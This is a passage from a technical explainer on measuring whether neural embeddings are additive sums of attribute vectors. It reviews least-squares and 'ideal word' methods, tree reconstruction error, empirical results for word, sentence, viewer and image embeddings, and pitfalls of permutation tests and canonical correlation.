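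Retrieval accuracy, or Hits@k, is how often the true embedding is among the k candidates nearest to the prediction. It depends on the number of candidates. A random guess has a 7 per cent chance of picking the right viewer group out of 14, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of picking the right sentence out of 1,000.

Squared error and cosine similarity can be almost perfect even when Hits@1 is 0. Suppose the embedding is (c, s/1000), so shape makes only a tiny difference, and the analyst lists colour as the only attribute. With the red round item removed, the prediction is the embedding of the red square item. The squared error is four millionths and the cosine similarity is almost 1, but the nearest embedding belongs to the wrong item. The same happens when each of the other three items is removed, so Hits@1 is 0. This is because squared error and cosine similarity mostly reflect the largest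 signals, while retrieval depends on whatever distinguishes an item from its neighbours.

### Why attribute vectors are not unique

The four equations in the example have infinitely many solutions. In one, red is (2, 1), blue is (−2, −1), round is (1, −1) and square is (−1, 1). If we add (10, 0) to both colour vectors and subtract it from both shape vectors, red becomes (12, 1) and round becomes (−9, −1), but their sum is still (3, 0), and the sums for the other three items don't change either. A single attribute vector therefore has no fixed meaning, but the difference between two values of the same attribute does. For example, red minus blue is (4, 2) in every solution.

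This freedom comes from redundant columns in A. Every item has exactly one colour and one shape, so the two colour columns add up to a column of ones, and so do the two shape columns. Any three of the four columns therefore determine the other, so the rank of A, the number of independent columns, is 3.

The same thing happened in a sentence experiment in *Compositional Fusion*. Guo and colleagues combined ten subjects, ten verbs and ten objects into 1,000 sentences such as "The cat sat on the mat". Their matrix A has 30 columns in three blocks of ten, and the columns in each block add up to a column of ones. That makes two columns redundant, so the rank is 28. The paper gives the solution as (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀU, but AᵀA has no inverse here.

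The text also mentions the pseudo-inverse, which does work here. When many solutions fit equally well, it picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. The slip in the formula doesn't affect the predictions, because every least-squares solution gives the same total for each sentence. This remains true when one sentence is removed, because the other 999 still determine its total.

The pseudo-inverse's choice of solution affects how the individual vectors can be interpreted. For the 14 viewer groups, it has to divide the average embedding between the gender vectors and the age vectors. With two genders and seven age groups, it minimizes the sum of squares by putting seven ninths of the average into each gender vector and two ninths into each age vector. Gender vectors could therefore be longer than age vectors simply because there are fewer of them. The two gender vectors could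 also look very similar because both contain seven ninths of the average.

### Centred attribute vectors

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, remove this ambiguity by giving the average a vector of its own. They write each embedding as

u = u₀ + (one vector for each attribute),

and require the vectors for all values of an attribute to add up to zero. If the embeddings are additive, exactly one set of vectors meets these conditions. They call these vectors "ideal words". In the example, u₀ is (0, 0), red is (2, 1), blue is (−2, −1), round is (1, −1) and square is (−1, 1). Each vector now has a definite meaning, as the difference between one value and the average of all values of the same attribute.

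These vectors are easy to find when the design is complete, meaning that every combination of values occurs exactly once. Trager and colleagues prove that in the best additive fit, u₀ is the average of all embeddings, and the vector for red is the average of the red items minus u₀. The two red items are (3, 0) and (1, 2), which average to (2, 1), so the vector for red is (2, 1) minus u₀. The result also holds for weighted averages if the weight of each combination is the product of the weights of its values.

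The averaging formula can fail when combinations are missing, and leaving an item out always removes one. Without the red round item, the only red item is (1, 2), the only round item is (−1, −2) and the overall average is (−1, 0). The formula then predicts (1, 2) + (−1, −2) − (−1, 0) = (1, 0) instead of (3, 0). Least squares avoids this error because it accounts for the remaining red item being square and the remaining round item being blue.

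An ideal word usually differs from the embedding of the word itself. Trager and colleagues give the example of "green house", which a language model may interpret as a greenhouse. The ideal word for "green" is an average over phrases such as "green bike" and "green house", so it mostly reflects the colour. In a test where CLIP was used to identify both the object in a picture and its state, labels built from ideal words were right 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.0 per cent for labels built from the embeddings of the separate words.

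### How restrictive is additivity?

Additive embeddings can occupy only a small part of a large space. Trager and colleagues show that if attribute i has nᵢ possible values, the embeddings span at most

1 + Σ(nᵢ − 1)

dimensions. One dimension is for the average, and each attribute adds one fewer than its number of values because its centred vectors add up to zero. For the 1,000 sentences, the limit is 1 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 28, the same as the rank of A. The embeddings in that experiment had 768 dimensions, and 1,000 arbitrary vectors would normally span all of them. Exact additivity is therefore a strong claim about sentences.

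In the colour-and-shape example, the limit is three dimensions and the embedding has only two, so the bound cannot rule out additivity. Staying within the limit does not prove additivity either, because the points must also form parallelograms. Trager and colleagues' exact statement of this condition is that embeddings are additive if and only if the difference between any two of them depends only on the attributes in which the items differ. For example, red round minus blue round and red square minus blue square are both (4, 2).

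The rank also determines how much harder it is to predict a left-out item than to fit it. In a complete design with N items and rank r, leaving an item out multiplies its error vector by 1/(1 − r/N). For the 1,000 sentences, this factor is 1.03, so leaving one out makes almost no difference. The factor is 2.3 for the 14 viewer groups, where the rank is 8, and 4 for the four coloured shapes. The test is more demanding on a small table because each prediction relies on few other items.

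### When should an embedding be additive?

Trager and colleagues offer an explanation for why trained models such as CLIP would produce sums. CLIP turns captions and images into vectors in the same space. It scores how well a caption matches an image by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. Raising e to the power of each score and rescaling the results to add up to 1 turns the scores into probabilities.

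Suppose we write a caption for every combination of some attributes, such as colour and shape. Trager and colleagues prove that the caption embeddings are exactly additive if and only if the attributes are conditionally independent given any image. Conditional independence here means that once we have seen the image, knowing the caption's colour doesn't help us predict its shape. The theorem assumes that the image vectors span the whole space.

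The proof relies on logarithms turning products into sums. If a caption's vector is a colour vector plus a shape vector, its score for an image is a colour score plus a shape score. Raising e to a sum gives a product, so the caption's probability is a colour factor times a shape factor, which is what independence means. For example, suppose the four embeddings in the running example are captions and an image has the vector (1, 0). The scores are 3 for red round, 1 for red square, −1 for blue round and −3 for blue square. Round scores 2 more than square for both colours, so it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as square for either colour.

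The other direction starts from independence. The probabilities are then products, so their logarithms, and therefore the scores, are sums of a colour part and a shape part. Each caption vector is then replaced with its best additive approximation, which is built from averages. Because the scores are already additive, this averaging leaves them unchanged for every image. Any difference between the new and old vectors must therefore be at right angles to every image vector. If the image vectors span the space, only the zero vector meets this condition, so the original embeddings were already additive. If the image vectors do not span the space, a caption embedding could have a non-additive part at right angles to all of them.

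The theorem concerns the model's own probabilities, which may differ from frequencies in the world. It allows attributes to be strongly correlated across a collection. Even if most red things are round, a clear photograph of a red square shows both its color and its shape, so neither has to be inferred from the other. A blurred photograph is more likely to break the condition, because deciding that the object is a tomato would make both "red" and "round" more likely.

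Trager and colleagues acknowledge that exact independence is a strict requirement and prove results for weaker conditions. If the most likely value of each attribute for a given image doesn't depend on the values of the other attributes, the additive approximations give the same best caption as the original embeddings. If the whole ranking of each attribute's values doesn't depend on the other attributes, for image vectors in every direction, the embeddings must be exactly additive. An embedding can therefore be less than exactly additive and still give the same best captions for the images that matter in practice.

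### Tree reconstruction error

*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) introduced a more general measure, tree reconstruction error, which also allows rules other than addition. The analyst describes each item as a tree of basic parts, then chooses a rule for combining vectors and a measure of distance. Optimisation finds the vectors for the basic parts that bring the rebuilt embeddings as close as possible to the real ones. The tree reconstruction error is the average remaining distance, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction. If the rule is addition and the distance is squared error, this is the same least-squares fit as AX = U.

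Other rules can represent order and grouping. A green square beside a blue triangle has the same four parts as a green triangle beside a blue square, so adding the parts gives the same vector for both. For such cases, Andreas used the rule Aθ + Bθ′, where θ and θ′ are the vectors to combine and A and B are matrices (A here is not the attribute matrix). This rule multiplies the first and second vectors by different matrices, which the optimisation learns together with the parts.

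This flexibility needs a limit. Andreas points out that if every item has its own tree, an unrestricted rule can always reach an error of 0 by looking up the correct embedding for each combination. A low error is informative only if the rule is too simple to do this.

One of Andreas's experiments compared the errors with people's judgements of how literal two-word phrases are. It used 100-dimensional embeddings of words and phrases, with addition as the rule and cosine distance as the measure of error. Phrases that people judged less literal tended to have higher errors, though the correlation between error and literalness was modest (−0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest.

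Another experiment showed that a low error can accompany poor performance. Andreas trained 100 pairs of programs in which one described objects to the other in a code they had to invent. Pairs whose codes had lower errors tended to lose less performance on new objects, but they also tended to perform worse overall. Many of the low-error codes were trivial, such as sending the same message every time. Likewise, if every item had the same embedding, the additive test would give a squared error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1. The shuffled baseline would reveal the problem, because shuffling identical embeddings leaves both scores unchanged.

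The main difference is that Andreas measures the error on the same items used to find the parts, while the additive test predicts items left out of the fit. Tree reconstruction error can therefore be low for a model with enough free parts to memorise the data. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning*, a 2019 paper, partly addresses this by dividing the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes, much as the additive test compares its scores with shuffled data. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) takes the vectors for a phrase and its two parts directly from a language model and fits only the rule that combines them. This tests whether the model's own vectors for the parts can predict its vector for the whole, whereas the additive test allows any attribute vectors that fit.

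## What have the two tests found in real embeddings?

Guo and colleagues have found signals with the correlation test in every kind of embedding they have tried. The additive test's results vary much more. Sums of attribute vectors predict the embeddings of sentences built from a template almost perfectly, but predict those of ordinary words poorly.

### Words

Word2vec gives each whole word one vector and ignores its spelling, so any information about suffixes in the vectors must come from the contexts in which the words appear. For example, words ending in "ly" are mostly adverbs and often stand next to verbs.

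Guo and colleagues looked for such information using MorphoLex, a database of the roots and affixes of 68,624 English words. They ran the correlation test on 15,342 words and 81 suffixes, with 50 shuffled pairings as the baseline. The true pairing had higher correlations than the shuffled pairings on every component they plotted. One yes-or-no signal could produce only one such component, so the vectors carry more than one distinct mixture of suffixes. The underlying signals may still be grammatical, because a vector that recorded only whether a word was an adverb, a noun or an adjective would also correlate with "ly", "ness" and "al".

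To test for meaning, Guo and colleagues used WordNet, a dictionary in which links such as "is a kind of" connect words. These links don't form a table of zeros and ones, so the team made embeddings from WordNet by training a model to fill in missing links. The model ranked the right word first 39 per cent of the time. Across 25,781 words, the 20 coordinates of these embeddings correlated more strongly with the 300 coordinates of word2vec than any shuffled pairing did. By the chance formula given earlier, unrelated tables of this size would reach a correlation of about 0.14. Word2vec and WordNet therefore share information about meaning, but the test can't identify which information, because the columns in both tables are unnamed.

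Word2vec did much worse on the additive test. Guo and colleagues took 278 words with one root and several suffixes, such as "weightlessly" and "sentimentalist", and predicted each left-out word from the sum of its root and suffix vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.44, higher than for any of 100 shuffled pairings. The true word was among the ten nearest 33 per cent of the time, compared with at most 8 per cent after shuffling. The error was 38.85, compared with at least 44.06 for shuffled data. A repeat in 2025 gave the same cosine similarity and an error of 39.85, compared with 43.91 for shuffled data.

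The sum therefore contains real information about a new word, but not much. A cosine of 0.44 corresponds to an angle of 64 degrees. Even when scaled to the best possible length, a prediction at that angle accounts for only about a fifth of the true vector's squared length (0.44² ≈ 0.19).

Some of this error may come from the test's set-up rather than from word2vec. The attribute matrix had 45 columns, and the 17 suffixes leave only 28 for roots. But the word list that Guo and colleagues published in 2025 contains more than a hundred roots, and some, like the root of "voyeuristically", occur only once. The test would have to predict such words from their suffixes alone. If the published list is right, the score of 0.44 partly measures how well suffixes alone predict a word.

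### Sentences built from a template

The embeddings of the 1,000 sentences that combine ten subjects, ten verbs and ten objects fit far better. Guo and colleagues computed these embeddings with SBERT and predicted each one from the other 999. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings was 98.44 per cent. The prediction identified the right sentence among all 1,000 in 99.5 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for any shuffled pairing. The error was 100.14, compared with at least 335.65 after shuffling.

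The discussion at the end of the same paper gives much lower similarities, 77 per cent in general and 64 per cent for sentences left out of the fit, and doesn't explain the difference. The higher figures are the better guide because they appear with the description of the experiment and its shuffled baseline. The lower ones may come from another model or an earlier run.

The design makes the task easy because each subject, verb and object occurs in 100 sentences, which gives the fit many examples of each, and the sentences differ only in these three parts. No subject also appears as an object, so the test never required distinguishing a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog.

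Some of the 99.5 per cent may also come from the template itself. Trager and colleagues compared CLIP's trained text encoder with an untrained one with random weights. Phrases with repeated words, such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue house", formed rough parallelograms in both encoders. The words king, queen, man, woman, boy and girl did so only after training, as did the names of countries and their capitals. An encoder can therefore turn repeated words into repeated vector parts before it has learnt anything about meaning. Guo and colleagues did not run the 1,000 sentences through an untrained model, so nobody knows how much of their result is due to training.

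### Sentences from real dialogues

In 2025, Guo and colleagues moved on to 2,458 sentences from a collection of dialogues with automated assistants. Each sentence has labels for three or four of 47 concepts. A request for an adventure film at a named cinema in Newark, for example, has the labels "location", "theatre name" and "genre". The "location" label records that the sentence names a place, but not which place.

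In the correlation test, the true pairing beat all 100 shuffled ones for both SBERT and OpenAI's embeddings. For the additive test, the team used the averages for the 90 combinations of concepts, which cover about 27 sentences each:

| Model | Cosine, true pairing | Cosine, shuffled | Hits@5, true pairing | Hits@5, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
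| Llama | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

Llama has the highest cosine similarity but the lowest retrieval accuracy. Its sentence embeddings all point in similar directions, so even shuffled pairings reach a similarity of 0.815. To compare layers within a model, Guo and colleagues divide the gain over shuffled data by the largest possible gain. If we use that score to compare the models in this table, Llama still ranks first, with (0.936 − 0.815)/(1 − 0.815) ≈ 0.65 against 0.56 for the other two. Which model looks most additive therefore depends on whether we measure similarity or retrieval accuracy.

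SBERT is a family of models. This experiment used one with 384 dimensions and the template experiment used one with 768, so the fall in retrieval accuracy from 99.5 to 59 per cent doesn't come from the change in sentences alone.

### Layers within SBERT

The smaller SBERT model has six layers. Layer 0 is the input to the first of them, with one vector for each word or word fragment. At every layer, Guo and colleagues averaged these vectors over the sentence, scaled the result to length 1 and repeated the additive test:

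| Layer | Cosine, true pairing | Cosine, shuffled | Gain | Share of possible gain | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.108 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.937 | 0.867 | 0.070 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.082 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 0.107 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.111 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.114 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.290 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

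Guo and colleagues conclude that additivity increases through the layers, peaks at layer 4 or 5 and drops at the last layer, which they suggest specialises in the task the model was trained for. Cosine similarity falls sharply at layer 6, but the score for shuffled data falls further, so the difference between the real and shuffled scores is largest there. Retrieval accuracy supports their conclusion only weakly, because the best layer and the last differ by about six groups out of 90.

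At layer 0, the model has not yet combined the words, so the sentence embedding is just an average of separate word vectors. Its retrieval accuracy is still 0.59, the same as at the last layer. An average of word vectors is additive by construction, and words like "cinema" or "restaurant" indicate which concepts a sentence mentions. Much of what the additive test detects in these sentences may therefore be which words they contain. An untrained BERT model reached 0.44 on the same task, which supports this reading.

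### Film viewers

Unlike a sentence, which shows its words, a film rating doesn't state the viewer's age or gender. Guo and colleagues trained their MovieLens embeddings on 90 per cent of the million ratings, without demographic data. The typical prediction error on the remaining ratings was 0.88 stars.

The correlation test compared the embeddings of all 6,040 viewers with their demographic attributes, and the true pairing gave a higher correlation than any of the 100 shuffled ones. In the 2025 version of the experiment, the early components had correlations about three times as high as in shuffled data. The chance level for a table of this size is about 0.13, so the highest correlation was probably near 0.4. Guo and colleagues found that the second component gave positive weights to both "female" and "age 18", so it mixes gender with age. They also list occupation as an attribute, but two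 genders and seven age groups already fill the nine columns of their table.

For the additive test, they used averages for groups of viewers, first by gender and age, then by occupation as well:

| Attributes | Groups | Cosine, true pairing | Cosine, shuffled | Hits@1, true pairing | Hits@1, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, age | 14 | 0.998 | 0.965–0.990 | 0.79 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Gender, age, occupation | 241 | 0.971 | 0.962–0.968 | 0.23 | 0.00–0.08 |

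With gender and age alone, the prediction identified 11 of the 14 groups, while the best shuffled pairing identified two. The vector for women of about 50 is therefore close to the sum of a vector for women and a vector for that age. Anyone who has only these embeddings still has information about gender and age. But the result applies to group averages, and doesn't show that anyone could work out a single viewer's age.

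Adding occupation makes the test harder in two ways, so the drop from 0.79 to 0.23 doesn't show that occupation combines less additively than gender or age. With 241 groups, there are many more wrong answers to choose from. The groups are also much smaller, with an average of 25 viewers instead of 431, so individual tastes cancel out less. Splitting each group at random and comparing the averages of its two halves would show how much of the error comes from this noise, but Guo and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

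The figures also changed with the training method. The 2023 embeddings came from DistMult, which relies on multiplication. The 2025 paper reports results for TransE, which adds the viewer's vector to the rating's and measures how close the sum is to the film's. For the same 14 groups, retrieval accuracy rose to 0.94, while cosine similarity fell to 0.97. The error fell from 0.47 to 0.04, but this may reflect a difference in scale between the two sets of embeddings.

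There is only weak evidence that a method that adds vectors during training produces more additive embeddings, though such an effect is plausible. Retrieval accuracy rose by only about two groups, and an appendix to the 2025 paper lists DistMult as its method.

### Compound words

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, used a model's own embeddings of a compound word's parts instead of fitted attribute vectors. For example, they combined the embeddings of "book" and "store" by a fixed or learnt rule and compared the result with the embedding of "bookstore". They tested six rules on 8,956 English compounds. The simplest rule was addition. The most successful was ridge regression, which learns a weight for how much each coordinate of the two parts contributes to each coordinate of the compound, and penalises large weights.

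As a baseline, they measured the cosine similarity between 1,000 random pairs of compounds, such as "bookstore" and "seashell". They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of similarities, which is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and grows as they overlap less:

| Model | Cosine, addition | Cosine, ridge | Divergence, addition | Divergence, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
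| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 | 0.501 |

For the three newer models, addition almost matches ridge regression on divergence, but its cosine similarity averages 0.77, against 0.87 for ridge regression. The near-tie on divergence may be an artefact. A common software routine returns the square root of the divergence, computed with natural logarithms, and this value can't exceed 0.833. If Nagar and colleagues used that routine, both rules score too close to the maximum for the measure to be useful in comparing them.

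BERT has the highest cosine similarity for addition, 0.891, but random pairs of compounds are often nearly as similar, so the divergence is only 0.289. Nagar and colleagues suggest several causes, including BERT's splitting of words into fragments and its use of context from both directions. Using context from both directions can't by itself prevent additivity, since SBERT does the same and fitted the template sentences almost perfectly. Nagar and colleagues' choice of vector may matter more. They used the output for a special marker at the start of the text, and Guo and colleagues point out that this vector is a poor measure of sentence similarity in the original BERT.

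The baseline is also a little too easy to beat. Suppose any two unrelated vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The sum of two of them then has a cosine similarity of 1.6/√3.6 ≈ 0.84 with any third one, because adding vectors strengthens what they all share. The summed vectors of two irrelevant words would be closer to "bookstore" than the vector for "seashell" is. A shuffled baseline avoids this problem because it gives each compound the parts of another compound.

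Nagar and colleagues also joined words at random to make 10,000 new compounds, such as "hemnut" and "zoodough". Addition predicted Mistral's embeddings of these slightly better than its embeddings of real compounds, with cosine similarities of 0.862 and 0.854. They conclude that additivity comes from the models' architecture and not their training data, but the experiment doesn't support this, because the models had learnt the separate words in training. Isolating the architecture's contribution would require an untrained model. An invented compound also has no established meaning, so its embedding can depend on little except its parts.

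Real compounds often have such a meaning. People had rated how easily they could predict each compound's meaning from its parts. The correlation between these ratings and how well the parts predicted the embedding was 0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI and 0.22 for Mistral, but −0.11 for BERT.

Addition worked better for phrases with a more regular meaning. Nagar and colleagues combined 25 adjectives with 25 nouns, as in "red ball", and addition gave a cosine similarity of 0.921 for Google and 0.893 for Mistral. In both models, the sum of "red" and "ball" was almost as close to "red ball" as the embedding of "red-colored ball" was. BERT's divergence rose to 0.542, still well below that of the other models.

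### Captions and images

Trager and colleagues measured how far CLIP's captions are from being additive in two collections of labelled pictures. MIT-States combines 115 adjectives with 245 objects, which makes 28,175 possible captions, and UT Zappos combines 16 properties with 12 types of shoe. For each collection, they found the best additive approximation and recorded the average distance between it and the real embeddings. They repeated this with an encoder that had random weights:

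| | MIT-States, trained | MIT-States, untrained | UT Zappos, trained | UT Zappos, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from additive approximation | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Distance between two captions | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Ratio | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

An untrained encoder places all captions close together, which makes every distance small, including the distances that led Trager and colleagues to suggest that embeddings are compositional even before training. The ratio takes this closeness into account, and by that measure the trained encoder is more additive than the untrained one in both collections.

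Trager and colleagues describe these figures as squared distances, which can't be right for the last column. Replacing every caption with the overall average is itself an additive approximation, and its average squared distance from the captions is half the average squared distance between two captions, so the ratio can't be above 0.5. For ordinary distances, the limit is about 0.71, and all four columns are within it. If the figures are ordinary distances, the sum of an adjective vector and a noun vector explains more than 80 per cent of the variation among trained captions in both collections, but almost none among the untrained shoe captions.

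As with compounds, the fit was worse for idiomatic phrases, such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple", than for similar literal phrases.

In the picture-labelling test described earlier, sums of 360 "ideal words" also did better than the 28,175 full captions, getting 11.5 per cent right against 7.7 per cent. For the shoes, the full captions did better, getting 12.4 per cent right against 10.8 per cent.

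In another experiment, Trager and colleagues searched for photographs of one particular item of clothing in a described setting. To find a particular shirt, they took the embedding of a caption about a person wearing a shirt, subtracted the average embedding of shirt pictures and added the average embedding of pictures of that shirt. They scored each search as one divided by the rank of the correct picture. The average score was 0.37, compared with 0.28 for a method that trains a new word for each item. Their method combines text and image embeddings and needs no extra training.

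For images, Uselis and colleagues found that the more additive a model's embeddings were, the better it recognised familiar concepts in combinations that were missing from the training data. That study treats each picture as a single combination of concepts. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked at scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. They calculated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes with that object in a given position. Then they rebuilt each scene as the sum of its two object vectors. The explained variance is the share of the differences between scenes that these sums reproduce:

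| Scenes | Encoder | Explained variance | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | CLIP | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Captions | untrained | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| PUG:SPARE images | CLIP | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| PUG:SPARE images | DINOv2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PUG:SPARE images | untrained | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| CLEVR images | CLIP | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| CLEVR images | DINOv2 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

These scores are high, especially as a random guess would pick the right caption once in 160,000 attempts. The untrained encoders again account for a good part of the explained variance, but much less of the retrieval accuracy.

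Uselis and colleagues also edited scene embeddings by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. With CLIP on the CLEVR images, the edited embedding matched the intended scene almost every time. Accuracy was still 97 per cent when the object vectors came from pictures of single objects, so a vector from one setting can work in another. DINOv2 was less accurate on the PUG:SPARE images, at 76 per cent.

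The parts in these sums are whole objects, so the sums can distinguish scenes that a sum of separate colours and shapes would confuse. Uselis and colleagues found that object vectors are themselves roughly sums of colour and shape vectors. But no simple rule describes how CLIP combines colours and shapes into objects, so embeddings can be close to additive in one set of parts and less so in another.

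### Why the fit varies so much

Dividing the error by the lowest error from any shuffled pairing removes the scale of the embeddings and makes it easier to compare experiments. For the experiments of Guo and colleagues in 2023, this gives:

| Items | Error relative to best shuffled pairing | Differences that the attributes leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.30 | none |
| Viewers by gender and age | 0.42 | individual tastes, largely averaged out |
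| Words | 0.88 | meanings that the root and suffixes don't determine |
| Viewers by gender, age and occupation | 0.95 | individual tastes, less averaged out |

The fit is best where the attributes cover everything that distinguishes the items. They do for the template sentences, because Guo and colleagues wrote those sentences from the attributes. They don't for real words, whose meanings can differ from what their roots and suffixes suggest. For example, "practically", one of the 278 words, often means "almost".

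A poor fit therefore doesn't prove that an embedding isn't additive. Suppose an analyst tests the four coloured shapes but lists only shape as an attribute. When the analyst removes the red round item, the only other round item is blue, so the test predicts (−1, −2) instead of (3, 0). The cosine similarity between these two vectors is −0.45, although the embedding is an exact sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the test may fail because attributes are missing or incomplete, as well as because an embedding really isn't additive.

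The template sentences avoid this ambiguity. The subject, verb and object fully determine each sentence, and SBERT always gives the same sentence the same embedding, so the remaining error must come from interactions between these attributes rather than from missing attributes or noise. If the reported error is a squared distance, as in the paper's formula, interactions account for about 30 per cent of the variation among the sentences. If it is an ordinary distance, as the label "L2 norm" in one table suggests, they account for about 9 per cent.

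## What does beating shuffled data prove?

The shuffled baseline tests the hypothesis that the items' attributes and embeddings are independent. If they are, the true pairing is like any other random pairing and has about a 1 per cent chance of beating all 100 shuffled ones. Beating them all is therefore good evidence that the attributes and embeddings are associated. It doesn't show that the embedding is additive, that the association is strong or that training created the association.

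An embedding can beat shuffled data in the additive test without being additive. Suppose 100 items, 25 of each combination of colour and shape, have the embedding (c, cs), where c and s are colour and shape coded as ±1. The test predicts the first coordinate perfectly from colour, but not the second, which depends on the combination. The average squared error is about 1.06, compared with about 2.08 for shuffled pairings. Shuffled scores vary by much less than this difference, so the result is significant even though half of the embedding's variance comes from an interaction.

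A weak association can also be significant if there are enough items. Among the 6,040 film viewers, a correlation of 0.04 between one attribute and one coordinate would be larger than about 99.8 per cent of shuffled correlations but explain only 0.16 per cent of the variance. Danyluik, Zeighami and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating permutation-based inference for partial least squares analysis of neuroimaging data*, found this problem in partial least squares, a relative of canonical correlation analysis that maximises covariance instead of correlation. They compared 64 brain measurements with 17 lifestyle risk factors in samples of 50 to 20,000 people. As the samples grew, all the components tended to become significant under ordinary shuffling. A component's strength and the similarity of its weights in two halves of the sample were better guides to whether it mattered.

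### The smallest possible p-value

The p-value is the probability that independent data would score at least as well as the real data. If b of B shuffled pairings score at least as well as the true one, the estimate is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The extra 1 counts the true pairing. Under independence, the true pairing is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1). With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is just below the 1 per cent level that Guo and colleagues use.

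With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. The text of *Compositional Fusion* gives 50 shuffles for the suffix experiment, although a figure caption gives 100. The 2025 paper also gives 50. If 50 is right, the suffix experiment can't support a claim at the 1 per cent level, however high the correlations are. Running more shuffles would lower the smallest possible p-value.

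Many programs calculate b/B instead, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that most published p-values from shuffling are too low by about 1/B.

A very small table can't give a low p-value. The four coloured shapes allow only 24 pairings, and eight of these fit the additive test perfectly because they only swap red with blue, round with square, or colour with shape. So the true pairing has a perfect score but a p-value of 8/24, or one third. The 14 groups of viewers don't have this problem because they allow about 87 billion pairings.

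Shuffling also assumes that items are interchangeable if the null hypothesis is true. Words from one family, such as "sentimentalist" and "sentimentalists", have similar vectors and share suffixes, so the 15,342 words may provide less evidence than the same number of independent items would. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis*, discuss the same issue for siblings in brain studies and recommend using only shuffles that preserve such relationships.

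### Testing components after the first

Simple shuffling is valid for the first canonical correlation but not for later ones. This matters because evidence for several signals usually depends on at least two components being above chance.

Suppose an embedding carries exactly one signal. The first canonical correlation reflects that signal, and the second is the highest correlation that chance produces in the rest of the data. Simple shuffling compares this second correlation with the second-highest correlation in shuffled data, which tends to be lower, so the second component looks significant too often.

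Winkler and colleagues measured error rates on 2,000 simulated pairs of unrelated tables, each with 100 items, and with 16 columns in one table and 20 in the other. With simple shuffling at the 5 per cent level, the first correlation was significant in 4.7 per cent of cases, close to the expected 5 per cent, but at least one component was significant in 18.3 per cent. The second component should count only if the first is also significant, so its rate should be 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent. Under simple shuffling it was 4.6 per cent.

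Their corrected procedure tests the components one at a time:

1. Run canonical correlation analysis on the true pairing and replace the columns of each table with its canonical variables. Keep the leftover directions of the wider table as extra columns.
2. To test component k, remove the first k − 1 canonical variables from both tables.
3. Shuffle the rows of one table many times and repeat the analysis each time. Count how often the highest correlation is at least as high as the true kth correlation, and calculate the p-value as above.
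4. Start with the first component and stop at the first one that isn't significant. The p-value to report for each component is the highest one so far.

This reduced the chance of any false positive to 4.7 per cent. Without the extra columns in the first step, the shuffled tables have fewer columns in which a chance match can occur, and the first component was falsely significant in 91 per cent of cases.

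The third step can also use Wilks's statistic, which pools all the remaining correlations. In simulations with many weak signals, it detected the first component 83 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the highest correlation alone. With one strong signal, the highest correlation did better, at 58 per cent compared with 42 per cent for Wilks's statistic.

Guo and colleagues compare each component with the same component in shuffled data, so their plots may overstate the number of real components. Comparing every component with the first shuffled component is quicker and more cautious. For the suffixes, the chance formula gives about 0.21 for that first shuffled component, so later components well above 0.21 would pass.

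Simple shuffling also fails when analysts first use regression to remove the effects of other variables, such as age, from both tables. Removing the effects of 20 variables from data on 100 items confines both tables to the same 80 dimensions, where chance correlations are higher. Shuffling one table moves it out of that space. The chance formula gives a correlation of about 0.83 for unrelated tables with 16 and 20 columns in 80 dimensions, but only 0.77 in 100, so the true pairing beats the shuffled ones even without any association.

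In simulations of this case, Winkler and colleagues found false positives 96.6 per cent of the time with 100 items and 7.7 per cent with 1,000, instead of the intended 5 per cent. They correct this by rewriting the adjusted data as a table with one row for each remaining dimension, here 80, and shuffling those rows.

### Cosine similarity and the shared average

When Guo and colleagues predicted the average embeddings of 14 groups of film viewers, even shuffled pairings had cosine similarities of 0.965 to 0.990. This can happen when all the embeddings share a large average, as the four coloured shapes did after we added (100, 100) to each.

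The normalised score, listed earlier for SBERT's layers as the share of possible gain, corrects for this:

(real − shuffled)/(1 − shuffled).

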